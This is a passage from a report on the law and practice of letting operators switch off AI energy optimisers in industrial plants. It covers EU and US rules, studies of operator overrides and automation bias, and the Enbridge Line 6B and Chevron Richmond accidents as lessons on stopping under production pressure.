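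Many energy-saving optimisers will probably fall outside the high-risk category, but calling a program an energy saver does not determine whether it is high-risk. An AI system can enter the category in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside conformity assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may have one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

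Both routes usually depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation", among other purposes. But its next paragraph overrides the exclusion for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

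A company therefore has to ask what would happen if the optimiser sent the worst settings it could. The answers differ between plants:

- In a data centre, bad cooling settings might overheat the servers. If local limits and fallback rules prevent any danger to people, the optimiser is probably not a safety component. Some doubt remains because the general definition mentions property, while the paragraph that overrides the exclusion mentions only health and safety.
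- At a waterworks, an optimiser might choose the chlorine dose as well as the pump speeds. A wrong dose could make people ill, so the optimiser could be high-risk even though its owner bought it to save money.
- In a refinery or chemical plant, bad settings could also endanger people, but these plants are not on the Annex III infrastructure list. The optimiser might still qualify through the product route, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment.

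The AI Act may therefore impose no stop requirement on the plants where a bad setpoint could do the most harm. EU law on major accident hazards still applies to many of these plants, but it was not written for AI optimisers.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, for example, classify an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk because it has a direct safety function. Software that improves an electricity grid by forecasting demand is not high-risk under the draft, because other systems handle the core safety functions. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the draft as excluding systems that optimise performance, efficiency or cost and have no direct protective function (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026).

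These examples offer limited reassurance because most of the excluded systems only forecast or advise, while an optimiser acts on the plant. That difference could matter, since the draft excludes a program that analyses traffic flow without changing the signals but includes one that adjusts the traffic lights. An energy optimiser has a similar purpose to the first program, but it controls equipment directly, as the second does.

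McCann FitzGerald also point out that the infrastructure category covers only companies that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive. One data centre could therefore have to comply while another running the same optimiser would not.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not be binding even in their final form. In the part on general principles, the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also dates from May, before the July amendment took effect.

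Independent safety trips strengthen a company's case that its optimiser is not high-risk, because the Commission relied on separate safety systems in its grid and gas-pipeline examples. The case is weaker if a trip shares a sensor with the optimiser.

Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is in the high-risk category. These measures must take into account the staff's experience and the setting in which they use the system. The July amendment softened this rule, and companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An operator's training could satisfy the rule without including any practice in stopping the system.

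### When the EU rules apply

The July amendment postponed the high-risk rules but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. These are the dates relevant to optimisers:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | In force since 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
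| New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Many optimisers will be exempt for longer. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a high-risk system on the market or in service before the rules apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's introduction, this also covers new copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A private water company could therefore install an optimiser in 2029 without having to meet Article 14, if the supplier first sold that model in 2027.

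The meaning of "significant design change" is less clear for a program that keeps learning. Daily retraining by the same method, as in the Trane trials, may not count as a design change, even if the program's behaviour changes considerably. Giving the program control of another valve looks more like one. A company that wants to rely on the exemption should ask the supplier for a written position on both cases.

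### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. A machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and the stop command must take priority over start commands. Most machines also need an emergency stop. Like ISO 13850, these rules don't guarantee a way to disengage an optimiser.

A more relevant requirement covers control systems that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve by itself. These systems must not make the machine go beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A robot cell with a speed optimiser that learns could come under this rule. A chiller or compressor is also a machine, but a whole refinery generally isn't, so an optimiser that coordinates a refinery unit may fall outside the rule.

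The July amendment also moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation is now the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's design rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26 of the AI Act. The supplier of a high-risk AI system in a robot cell will have to provide a way to stop it, but the Act will not require the factory to give someone on shift the authority to stop it, unless the system also has a use listed in Annex III.

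### An older EU rule for the unreachable supervisor

EU law addressed the night-shift operator's problem long before the AI Act. Under the 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work, if people are in serious and imminent danger and a worker cannot contact the immediate superior, the employer must ensure that the worker can take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences, given the worker's knowledge and the technical means available. The employer must not put the worker at a disadvantage for doing so, unless the worker was careless or negligent.

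Within its scope, this rule deals with ability, permission and protection. But it would seldom apply to disengaging an optimiser, because strange valve movements or warming servers are not usually a serious and imminent danger to anyone. An operator who disengages the optimiser before the danger becomes that serious has to rely on the company's own promise of protection.

### What Montana removed from its bill

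Montana came close to requiring a disengagement control. The original version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required companies using AI to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to ensure that they could disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have needed a risk management policy that included a fallback, and to review and test that policy every year.

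Montana legislators removed the bill's requirements for a way to disable the AI, a fallback and an annual test. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the amended bill on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The enacted text, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. A company can write the policy after it deploys the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

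Even this may not apply to an energy optimiser. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", but does not define that phrase. It also exempts AI intended for a "narrow procedural task". A company could argue that adjusting a cooling setpoint is such a task, while someone harmed by a bad setpoint could argue that the decision was consequential.

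The law's main purpose explains some of the change. It protects the right to own and use computing resources and allows the state to restrict that right only under strict conditions, so a duty to build shutdown controls fitted awkwardly into it. The original duty also had a weakness, because "a reasonable amount of time" could be longer than the 12 minutes before a tank overflows. But it would at least have required a company to build a way of taking back control and to test its fallback plan.

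When Montana acted, MultiState knew of only one other explicit "right to compute" proposal, a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire. Arizona had just passed a narrower law that stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home. Neither measure, as MultiState describes it, requires a plant to be able to disengage its AI. State AI law changes quickly, so a company elsewhere should check its own state's current rules. The US "kill switch" bills of 2026, described in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, target developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems.

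### Controllers' authority in US pipeline control rooms

The US Department of Transportation's control-room rules for gas and hazardous-liquid pipelines, which date from 2009, are a better model for the operator's authority, although they have nothing to do with AI. In these rules, "operator" means the pipeline company, and "controller" means the person at the screen.

A pipeline company must define in written procedures the controller's authority and responsibility to make decisions and act in normal operation, and the controller's role in abnormal conditions and emergencies. It must also record each handover of responsibility between shifts. At least once a year, it must test its communication plan for running the pipeline safely by hand.

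The company must also define who else may direct or overrule the controller's technical actions, and what qualifications they need. A similar rule would help at a plant with an optimiser. If a production manager rang at 3 a.m. and told the operator to leave the optimiser on, the operator could check whether the manager was authorised to give that instruction, and treat it as advice if not.

The pipeline rules let the company decide how much authority the controller has, so it could still require approval for some shutdowns. But it must put that choice in writing before an emergency, and inspectors can examine it. The rules cover only pipelines, so other plants would have to adopt this practice voluntarily.

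### What the company should put in writing

Since few of these rules clearly apply to an ordinary energy-saving optimiser, the company's own procedure has to do most of the work. It could be as short as this:

> The operator on shift may disengage the optimiser at any time without asking anyone, and must do so at the limits and warning signs listed at the panel. The operator informs the supervisor after a stop. Nobody may order the operator to keep the optimiser running. The company will not discipline an operator, or reduce their pay or bonus, for a stop made in good faith.

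The company must also ensure every shift has a working stop button. The ban on ordering operators to keep the optimiser running is stricter than the pipeline rules, but it is workable if the fallback can take over the optimiser's work.

Shutting down the whole plant costs far more, so a company may reasonably want the operator to get a second opinion first if there is time. The procedure should name a deputy and a time limit. For example, the operator might ring the supervisor and then the deputy, and decide alone if neither has answered within five minutes. The operator should not have to call anyone when a person is in danger or the plant has reached a limit that requires a shutdown.

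## How often operators switch optimisers off, and how to tell whether they were right

A company that lets its operators stop the optimiser freely will want to know whether they stop it at the right times. The number of times they press the button is easiest to measure, but a manager can learn very little from it alone.

### Four outcomes

On any shift, the operator either stops the optimiser or leaves it running, and a stop is either needed or not:

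| | A stop was needed | Continuing would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator stopped in time** | Needed stop made | Unneeded stop |
| **Operator did not stop, or stopped too late** | Missed stop | Rightly left running |

Operators use the control appropriately if they make nearly all the needed stops without making so many unneeded ones that the optimiser is no longer worth having. To judge this, a plant needs to measure the share of needed stops that operators made and the share of safe shifts on which they stopped the optimiser anyway.

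The table sorts cases by what was really happening in the plant, which the operator may have had no way of knowing. An unneeded stop can therefore be a good decision. In the earlier false-alarm example, 33 of every 34 disengagements were unneeded, and the policy still saved money.

Suppose two plants each record four stops in 1,000 shifts. One plant had four faults, and its operators caught them all. The other had 12 faults, and its operators caught two, missed ten, and made two unnecessary stops. A manager who sees only the number of stops can't tell these plants apart.

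The ten missed stops may stay hidden for years. An unneeded stop appears in the log with a time and reduces savings, but a missed stop often does neither, because a safety trip acts or the fault clears by itself. If one missed stop in 50 ends in an accident, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the ten will.

Necessary stops can also be hard to recognise. If an operator disengages the optimiser in time, nothing bad happens, and nobody sees what the optimiser would have done next. Courts have a similar problem with bail, because they can observe how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for such incomplete records. They found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than a predictive algorithm when they overrode it. A plant judging its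 operators' stops has the same gap in its records, though the finding about judges does not carry over to control rooms.

### Hindsight in accident reports

Missed stops are mostly discovered in accident investigations, by people who already know how events turned out. Baruch Fischhoff's psychology experiments in the 1970s showed that people who know an outcome think it was more predictable than it was, and are largely unaware of the effect. An investigator may see a new 1 °C gap between two thermometers as the start of the disaster, when to the operator it may have been one of several odd readings that night.

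Investigators also seldom study the shifts on which the same sign appeared and nothing happened. Somebody who read ten accident reports would find the warning sign from the false-alarm example in about six of them. They might conclude that any competent operator should have acted on it, because nobody wrote reports about the far more common shifts on which the sign was harmless.

Knowing that an accident happened can also turn people against an optimiser that did nothing wrong. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), a conference paper, mentions plants where people unfairly blame the advanced control for an incident. (Advanced process control is the industry's usual name for predictive control and similar methods.)

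### How much of the time predictive control is on

Model predictive control has the longest industrial record of any optimiser, going back to about 1980. Plants usually measure its use by uptime, also called the service factor, which is the share of time it is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* gives an average uptime of 86 per cent in a survey reported by Shell, and 77 per cent in a study of ethylene plants. At those rates, the controllers were off for about 51 and 84 days a year.

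Both figures come from an article published in 2002, so they are weak evidence about plants today. Its author, David Shook, also estimates that a quarter of these controllers fail within months of commissioning and another 40 per cent within about three years, mostly because they lack support and monitoring. He cites no source for this breakdown, and he was an executive at Matrikon, a process-software company with an interest in selling monitoring.

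Uptime doesn't show how often operators switch a controller off. A controller that is on for 86 per cent of the year is off for about 1,200 hours. Those hours could be one long outage while engineers wait for a new analyser, which would show almost nothing about operators' judgement, or 1,200 separate one-hour stops by operators who distrusted the controller.

A controller can also be on and do almost nothing. In *Switching off*, the consultant Howard Boder recounts being called to a refinery where an optimiser covering a catalytic cracker and several distillation units had been off for a long time. The operators had gradually tightened the limits on most flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had no room to make adjustments. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

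A few modest changes to an optimiser's limits can remove most of its room to operate. If an operator narrows the permitted range of a column's top temperature from 10 °C to 2 °C, and the range of its steam flow from 10 tonnes an hour to 2, each range shrinks to a fifth of its original width. The optimiser can then use only a twenty-fifth of the original combinations of temperature and steam flow.

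Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, worked out what such narrowing costs. They took 48 hours of data from a distillation column in a refinery's cracking unit, where the predictive controller handled 47 variables. For each limit that operators had tightened, they put the documented value back, recalculated the best operating point and compared the results:

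loss = J(operator's limit) − J(documented limit)

Here J is the cost that the controller minimises. Vargan and colleagues closely examined one point at which seven limits were constraining the controller. Four matched the technical documentation, and operators had tightened the other three, in one case only from 369 to 368. During the two days, the operators restored one of these three after 12 hours. Vargan and colleagues recommend a closer look at the other two.

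The method needs little enough computation to run every hour, and the refinery uses it. Its weakness is that it calculates the loss with a copy of the controller's model. If an operator tightened a limit because that model was wrong, the calculated loss may be money the plant could never have made.

Companies tend to measure more than uptime as they gain experience. In a discussion published by AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, one speaker says a company first asks whether the control is on, then whether it is moving the valves as intended, and finally how much money it is making.

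### Why operators switch it off

Boder lists reasons for switching optimisers off that he has come across in 39 years of work. The list includes both good and bad reasons, but he gives no counts, so it can't show which are most common.

Operators sometimes stop a controller because it really is performing badly. Its model may have been built when the plant ran at a different feed rate. It may lack a limit that operators care about, or rely on a poor estimate of product quality. A model built from plant data can also be physically impossible because a meter was inaccurate. For example, it might predict 103 tonnes of product from 100 tonnes of extra feed.

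Business changes can have the same effect. Engineers may tune a controller to raise output while the plant can sell everything it makes. If demand then falls and the aim becomes cutting costs, the plant runs against different limits, which the engineers may never have tested. Oil & Gas Journal notes that operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes the plant towards limits they find illogical.

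In other cases the controller is right and the operator doesn't see why. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give an example in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its maximum. Separate conventional controllers would bring one moisture back to target and leave the other well off. The predictive controller lets the first moisture drift a little so that the second can come closer to its target. An operator used to separate controllers may think the predictive controller has overreacted and switch it off unnecessarily.

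That example has only two inputs and two outputs, and large controllers have dozens. Forbes and colleagues warn that an operator who doesn't understand the control actions may turn the controller off for the rest of the shift.

The display may be partly to blame for unneeded stops. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) analysed what operators of predictive controllers have to notice and work out. The existing displays spread tables of numbers over several pages and did not support operators well in monitoring the controller, diagnosing its problems or adjusting it. The researchers designed a graphical alternative. The study does not cover how often operators stop the controller, but it matters for judging those stops, because an unneeded stop is mainly a design fault if the operator would have had to compare several pages of numbers to see that the controller was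 right.

Boder also describes operators who missed the training because they were on leave, or who normally work outside and were covering at the panel. He considers it legitimate for them to switch off a controller that nobody has explained to them. Other operators prefer to run the unit by hand. When one part of a large controller misbehaves, operators tend to switch off all of it instead of isolating the problem, so the size of the controller affects how much optimisation is lost per stop.

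### Overrides in warehouses and shops

Warehouses and retailers can ignore some of their operators' stops at random to find out which were needed, because a badly chosen price or box rarely hurts anybody, but a chemical plant can't do this safely.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers at Alibaba warehouses. The packers received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to fill it, and departed from them for 5.8 per cent of packages. Some packers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others found the instructions too hard to carry out exactly, or didn't want to follow them. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

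The researchers trained a program to predict which packages people would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than telling the packers to obey. In a randomised trial, the switching rate for the targeted packages fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. A plant could similarly find the situations in which operators most often disengage the optimiser and change how the optimiser behaves in them.

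Overrides can cost money on average and still be valuable in some cases. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, plausibly because new products have a short sales history and a merchant's own knowledge therefore adds more.

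The experiments closest to the case of an industrial optimiser are those at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, because its algorithm sets prices by default and people step in only when they disagree. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that human prices made up about 7 per cent of daily price observations. The managers who set them knew about fashion trends that the algorithm couldn't detect, but they gave each product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary the discount by country.

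In an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, the researchers blocked some of the human prices that they expected to do worst, and profits rose. They then ran a larger experiment with 650,000 products in eight countries, blocking human prices whether they looked good or bad. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. The human prices that the researchers had expected to do well did increase profits. Overall, the useful and harmful interventions roughly cancelled out, but the researchers could partly tell them apart beforehand by comparing the profit margins predicted for the human and algorithmic prices.

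These studies are good evidence that people sometimes have information an algorithm lacks, and that an average override rate hides a mix of good and bad decisions. They are much weaker evidence about stopping a whole system. When a manager changes one price, the algorithm still sets all the others, but an operator who disengages an optimiser hands everything to the fallback, so the result depends on the fallback as well as the operator's judgement. The operator may also have only minutes to decide.

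Average profit is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a harmful fault occurs on one shift in 1,000, and a plant runs a three-month trial with three shifts a day, or about 270 shifts. The chance that the trial includes no such fault is 0.999^270, or about 76 per cent. Every stop would then look like a waste of money, even if the operators would have caught the next fault.

### Leaving the optimiser on for too long

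Operators can also trust an optimiser too much. Forbes and colleagues describe one operator who keeps switching the controller off and another who leaves all responsibility to it, then blames it for every problem. The second operator would make few unneeded stops, and the uptime figure would look excellent.

Laboratory experiments show how large this effect can be. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, and gave some of them a computer aid that monitored the gauges and was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable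 contradicted it.

Other work suggests that how well people monitor a machine depends on whether they have other tasks and whether the machine's reliability varies. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while they also steered and managed fuel (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 1993). The volunteers were much worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures efficiently. Control-room operators usually have other work to do, so their situation is closer to the experiment with several tasks.

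The percentages won't carry over to a plant, where operators have years of experience and faults develop more slowly. But faults are far rarer in a plant than in these experiments, which probably makes them harder to notice. In the formaldehyde-plant experiment described earlier, people with an AI adviser also scored lower on awareness of what was happening, although its advice was generally useful.

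### Should managers aim for fewer disengagements?

A manager who sees 30 disengagements a month may reasonably want 10. A predictive controller can make small corrections every minute, day and night, and Boder says it does this better than even the best operator. Every hour it is off costs money. Many stops come from habit, missed training or a poor display, and the car-parts experiment suggests that people's overrides can lose money on average. The speaker in the AFPM discussion recommends telling the organisation each month what the control has earned and what the plant has lost by not optimising it.

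The argument fails when operators switch the optimiser off because its model is wrong. Suppose a heater warms 100 tonnes of liquid an hour, and a controller adjusts the steam to hold the outlet temperature. Let e be the gap between the temperature and its target. The controller makes the move that its model predicts will cancel this gap. If the model's gain (the temperature change per unit of steam) is Kₘ and the plant's true gain is K, the gap that remains after the move is

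e × (1 − K/Kₘ)

With a perfect model, K equals Kₘ and the gap disappears. Suppose demand falls and the plant heats only 40 tonnes an hour. The same extra steam warms the smaller flow 2.5 times as much, so K/Kₘ is 2.5 and each move multiplies the gap by −1.5. A temperature 1 °C too low becomes 1.5 °C too high, then about 2.3 °C too low, then 3.4 °C too high. Real predictive controllers move more cautiously and can tolerate some model error, but a large enough error still causes growing swings.

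Operators on every shift are right to disengage this controller while its model is wrong, so the number of disengagements will stay high until an engineer corrects the model. A target for fewer stops would give operators a reason to leave the bad model running. They could also meet the target by keeping the controller switched on and tightening its limits until it did nothing, which would hide the fault from the engineers.

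Some plants prevent this by letting operators only turn the controller on or off and change a few essential limits. Boder says few sites do this, partly because it restricts good operators. But he sees an advantage in it, because engineers have to deal with the cause of a problem properly when operators can only switch the controller off. At such a plant, a rise in disengagements after a change of feed would be useful information.

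Managers should therefore try to reduce disengagements by fixing their causes. If one outdated model causes ten stops a month, correcting it prevents them without asking operators to be less cautious. This work takes skilled people, and plants often lack them. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in Japan in which a third of the companies using predictive control called dealing with its deterioration a major problem.

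### How a plant can measure appropriate use

No single number covers all four outcomes. A plant can estimate how often each one occurs by reviewing some of its stops and some of the shifts without a stop, and by staging faults for which the right response is already known.

A control engineer and an experienced operator from another shift could review, say, ten stops a month. To limit hindsight bias, they should first see only the readings and displays available up to the moment of the stop, and write down what they would have done. They should then look at what happened afterwards. If the optimiser kept calculating settings after the stop without applying them, engineers can run those settings through a simulator to estimate what would have happened. The reviewers should be free to answer "can't tell", because forcing a verdict on every case would make the results look more precise than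 they are.

They should record two separate judgements, whether the stop was needed and whether it was reasonable given what the operator knew.

Most plants never review shifts on which the operator didn't stop the optimiser, although this is where the missed stops are. A purely random sample is an inefficient way to find them. If 1,000 of these shifts include ten on which the operator should have stopped the optimiser, a random sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of the ten.

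Reviewers can find missed stops more efficiently by starting with the shifts on which a listed warning sign appeared. At the earlier rates, a sign would appear on about six of the ten bad shifts and 20 of the 990 good ones, so reviewers would find about six missed stops by examining about 26 shifts. They still need to check a small random sample of the remaining shifts, because the other four missed stops gave no listed sign, and finding even one of them might show what to add to the list. Reviewers can also use these checks to find limits that operators tightened and never restored.

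Real faults are too rare for a reliable measure of how often operators fail to stop the optimiser when they should, so engineers also have to stage some. A simulator is the safest place to do this. On the live plant, they could stage only harmless faults, such as a request from the optimiser for a slightly wasteful setpoint well within the operating limits. They would also need to keep every trip armed and have a supervisor ready to end the exercise.

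If operators stop the optimiser in 16 of 20 staged faults, the observed rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent. Operators who expect a test will also be more alert than usual, so the rate in normal operation is probably lower than the measured one.

The exercise should also include correct behaviour that looks strange, such as the trade-off on the paper machine. Otherwise an operator who stopped the optimiser at every surprise would get a perfect score. Suppose the exercise has ten faults and ten harmless surprises. An operator who stops for nine of the faults and two of the surprises is telling them apart fairly well. An operator who stops for nine of each catches just as many faults but isn't distinguishing them from the surprises.

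## How production pressure affects the decision to stop

Production pressure is any incentive, instruction or expectation that gives an operator something to lose by stopping the optimiser. On a real shift, she may lose a bonus or the goodwill of colleagues who then have to run the plant by hand, or end up arguing with a manager. She faces none of these consequences when she stops the optimiser during a staged fault. Production pressure can explain why an operator who has noticed a fault, and has the right to act, still leaves the optimiser running.

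Direct evidence from AI optimisers is scarce here too. The most useful evidence comes from studies of gas and water workers and from two accidents, one at a pipeline and one at a refinery, neither of which involved an AI optimiser.

### Five kinds of pressure

The earlier rule for stopping compared the chance of a harmful fault with C / (e × L), where C is the cost of stopping, L is the loss from the fault, and e is the chance that stopping prevents that loss. For the company, C is mostly lost savings. The operator has her own C and L, so she may decide differently.

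Bonuses and targets are the easiest pressures to put into numbers. Suppose a plant pays each operator $400 a month if the optimiser is on for at least 95 per cent of the time. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the optimiser can be off for 36 of them. Once it has been off for 35, the next two-hour stop costs each operator $400. If an operator thinks an accident would cost her $20,000 in lost pay, and stopping would prevent it 80 per cent of the time, she gains by stopping only when the chance of a fault is above 400 / (0.8 × 20,000), or 2.5 per cent. The company's threshold in the earlier example was 0.5 per cent. When the chance of a fault is between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent, she gains by leaving the optimiser on, even though the company would want it off.

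Some orders to keep the optimiser running are explicit, as when a production manager rings to say that it must stay on until a tanker has loaded. Others are phrased as questions, such as whether the stop could wait until morning, and these are harder for a company to ban in writing.

The log records unnecessary stops but seldom records failures to stop when needed. This gives an operator who fears blame a reason to leave the optimiser on, and she may do so even if nobody has ever threatened her.

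Peer expectation comes from the coworkers who have to deal with the consequences of a stop. If the fallback needs constant attention, a stop at 5 a.m. gives the day shift a harder morning, and the operator has to face them at the handover.

The belief that the next crew will face the same problem anyway makes stopping seem pointless, though it doesn't add to the drawbacks of stopping. If the operator expects the day shift to switch the optimiser back on with the same faulty model, she will put e close to zero, and then hardly any chance of harm will seem high enough to justify a stop. Somebody has to repair the model, because a promise not to punish her does not change her estimate of e.

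### Enbridge's Line 6B, Michigan, 2010

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Its operators worked in Edmonton, Alberta, and each ran several pipelines. On 25 July 2010 the pipe burst near Marshall, Michigan, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The operators did not find out for 17 hours, and in that time they restarted the line twice. The restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81 per cent of the total spill.

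The timeline below comes from the final investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The NTSB's earlier factual report, *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), gives more detail about the telephone calls.

| Time (Eastern) | Signals available | What staff did |
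|---|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | Three alarms almost at once as pressure at the Marshall pump station collapsed; a severe leak alarm within five minutes | Completed the shutdown and attributed the alarms to a gap in the oil |
| 26 July, 4:04 a.m. | Repeated leak alarms; almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Pumped for about an hour, then shut down |
| 6:35 a.m. | Far more oil pumped in than delivered | Discussed the difference and agreed to a second start |
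| 7:20 a.m. | More leak alarms; still almost no pressure | Pumped for about half an hour, then shut down |
| 10:16 a.m. | The day shift had found the sudden pressure drop in the records | Asked a regional manager about sending someone to walk the line; he thought it unnecessary and approved a third start |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas-company worker rang to report oil in a creek | Began closing valves within a minute |

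Staff thought they were seeing column separation, in which a pocket of vapour breaks the column of oil. Column separation looks much like a leak on the screen. Operators fix it by pumping in more oil, but this makes the spill worse if the pipe has ruptured.

The volumes should have ruled out this explanation, or at least cast serious doubt on it. By the second restart, staff had worked out that they had put in about 1,600 cubic metres of oil and taken out 270. They estimated that roughly 630 had drained from the pipe during the shutdown and needed replacing, which left about 700 unaccounted for. The analyst who interpreted the leak alarms said the oil was filling the line.

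The operator could shut the line down whenever he thought it would be safer, and the NTSB says operators could do so "without the fear of repercussion". After a 1991 spill in Minnesota, in which staff also mistook a rupture for column separation, Enbridge told operators to shut a line down if they could not explain abnormal conditions within ten minutes. On the night of the Marshall spill, a colleague suggested using a draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to fill the line. The shift lead put that time at about 20 minutes, but they pumped for an hour.

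The restart was also subject to a check. According to the NTSB, a shift lead suggested consulting regional management before trying again. He and the on-call supervisor looked up the procedure and asked the analyst how to classify the alarm. The analyst called it false, so the procedure allowed them to resume without consulting the region. The terminal operator in Sarnia also thought there might be a leak, but the analyst dismissed his concern.

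In its statement of probable cause, NTSB attributes the rupture to cracks in corroded pipe and the long delay partly to inadequate training. It does not name production pressure. In its analysis, it adds that the team deferred to an analyst who had gone beyond his role, and that staff had got used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. The regional manager took the lack of calls from the public as a sign that nothing had burst.

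Some of the evidence weighs against production pressure as an explanation. On the day of the rupture, the scheduling department moved the planned shutdown by an hour after an operator raised concerns about it, so the schedule was evidently open to discussion.

The on-call supervisor saw two choices, treating the alarms as a leak or trying again. Trying again took half an hour, while declaring a leak meant sending emergency notifications and keeping the line shut. This difference may have made column separation a more welcome explanation, but that is an inference the NTSB does not draw. The alarms also look more damning in hindsight. The night analyst said that on a typical shift, three of every five calls he received turned out to be column separation.

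The end of the shift may also have mattered. After the second attempt, the line's operator told the Sarnia terminal that "something about this feels wrong". In the same conversation, according to the NTSB, the terminal operator mentioned going home and having a few days off, and the line's operator said they would not try again on their shift. They had stopped pumping, but they passed the problem to the next crew as a supposed column separation rather than a suspected leak.

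Line 6B is therefore better evidence about restarts than about production pressure. The staff stopped the line twice but did not keep it stopped until somebody had ruled out a leak. The equivalent mistake with an optimiser would be to disengage it after strange behaviour, accept a familiar explanation and re-engage it an hour later.

### Chevron's Richmond refinery, 2012

On the afternoon of 6 August 2012, a worker at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found oil dripping from an insulated pipe on a crude distillation unit. Nobody could isolate that section of pipe while the unit was running, so staff had to either shut down the unit or work on a live leak.

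Managers, operators and the refinery's firefighters gathered at the unit. They kept it running while crews put up scaffolding and began removing the insulation to find the source of the leak. The leak grew worse, and the pipe ruptured at about 6:30 p.m., more than two hours after the leak was discovered. A cloud of hydrocarbon vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All survived, six with minor injuries. In the following weeks about 15,000 local people sought medical treatment.

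In its 2015 final report, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traced the rupture to corrosion that had thinned the pipe over many years. The thinning was not visible to the people standing beneath the pipe, but they could see that a flammable liquid was escaping, that the leak was growing and that they couldn't isolate it.

Every employee had what Chevron called Stop Work Authority. The CSB found that some of those removing the insulation were uncomfortable doing so, and some recommended shutting down the unit. They left the decision to the managers present, and nobody formally used the authority. Chevron's surveys had found that employees became less willing to use it between 2008 and 2010.

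The CSB went further than the NTSB in connecting the failure to pressure. It criticised decision-making at the refinery that favoured running units despite hazardous leaks. It also listed reasons why a stop-work programme can fail. People may think someone more senior should decide, be reluctant to speak up and delay the work, or fear reprisal. These are general explanations, and the CSB did not establish which, if any, applied to each person that afternoon. Some may simply have thought the managers knew more about the pipe.

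Having managers present probably made it harder for anyone else to stop the work. An operator alone at a panel has to make the decision herself, but in a group that includes her boss, she can recommend a shutdown, feel that she has done her duty and wait. The CSB called for refineries to have a written protocol for responding to leaks, which would give such a group a rule to follow so that it didn't have to depend on somebody being willing to overrule the others.

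### What gas and water workers do

Accident reports describe only days that went badly. Field studies can show what happens on ordinary ones.

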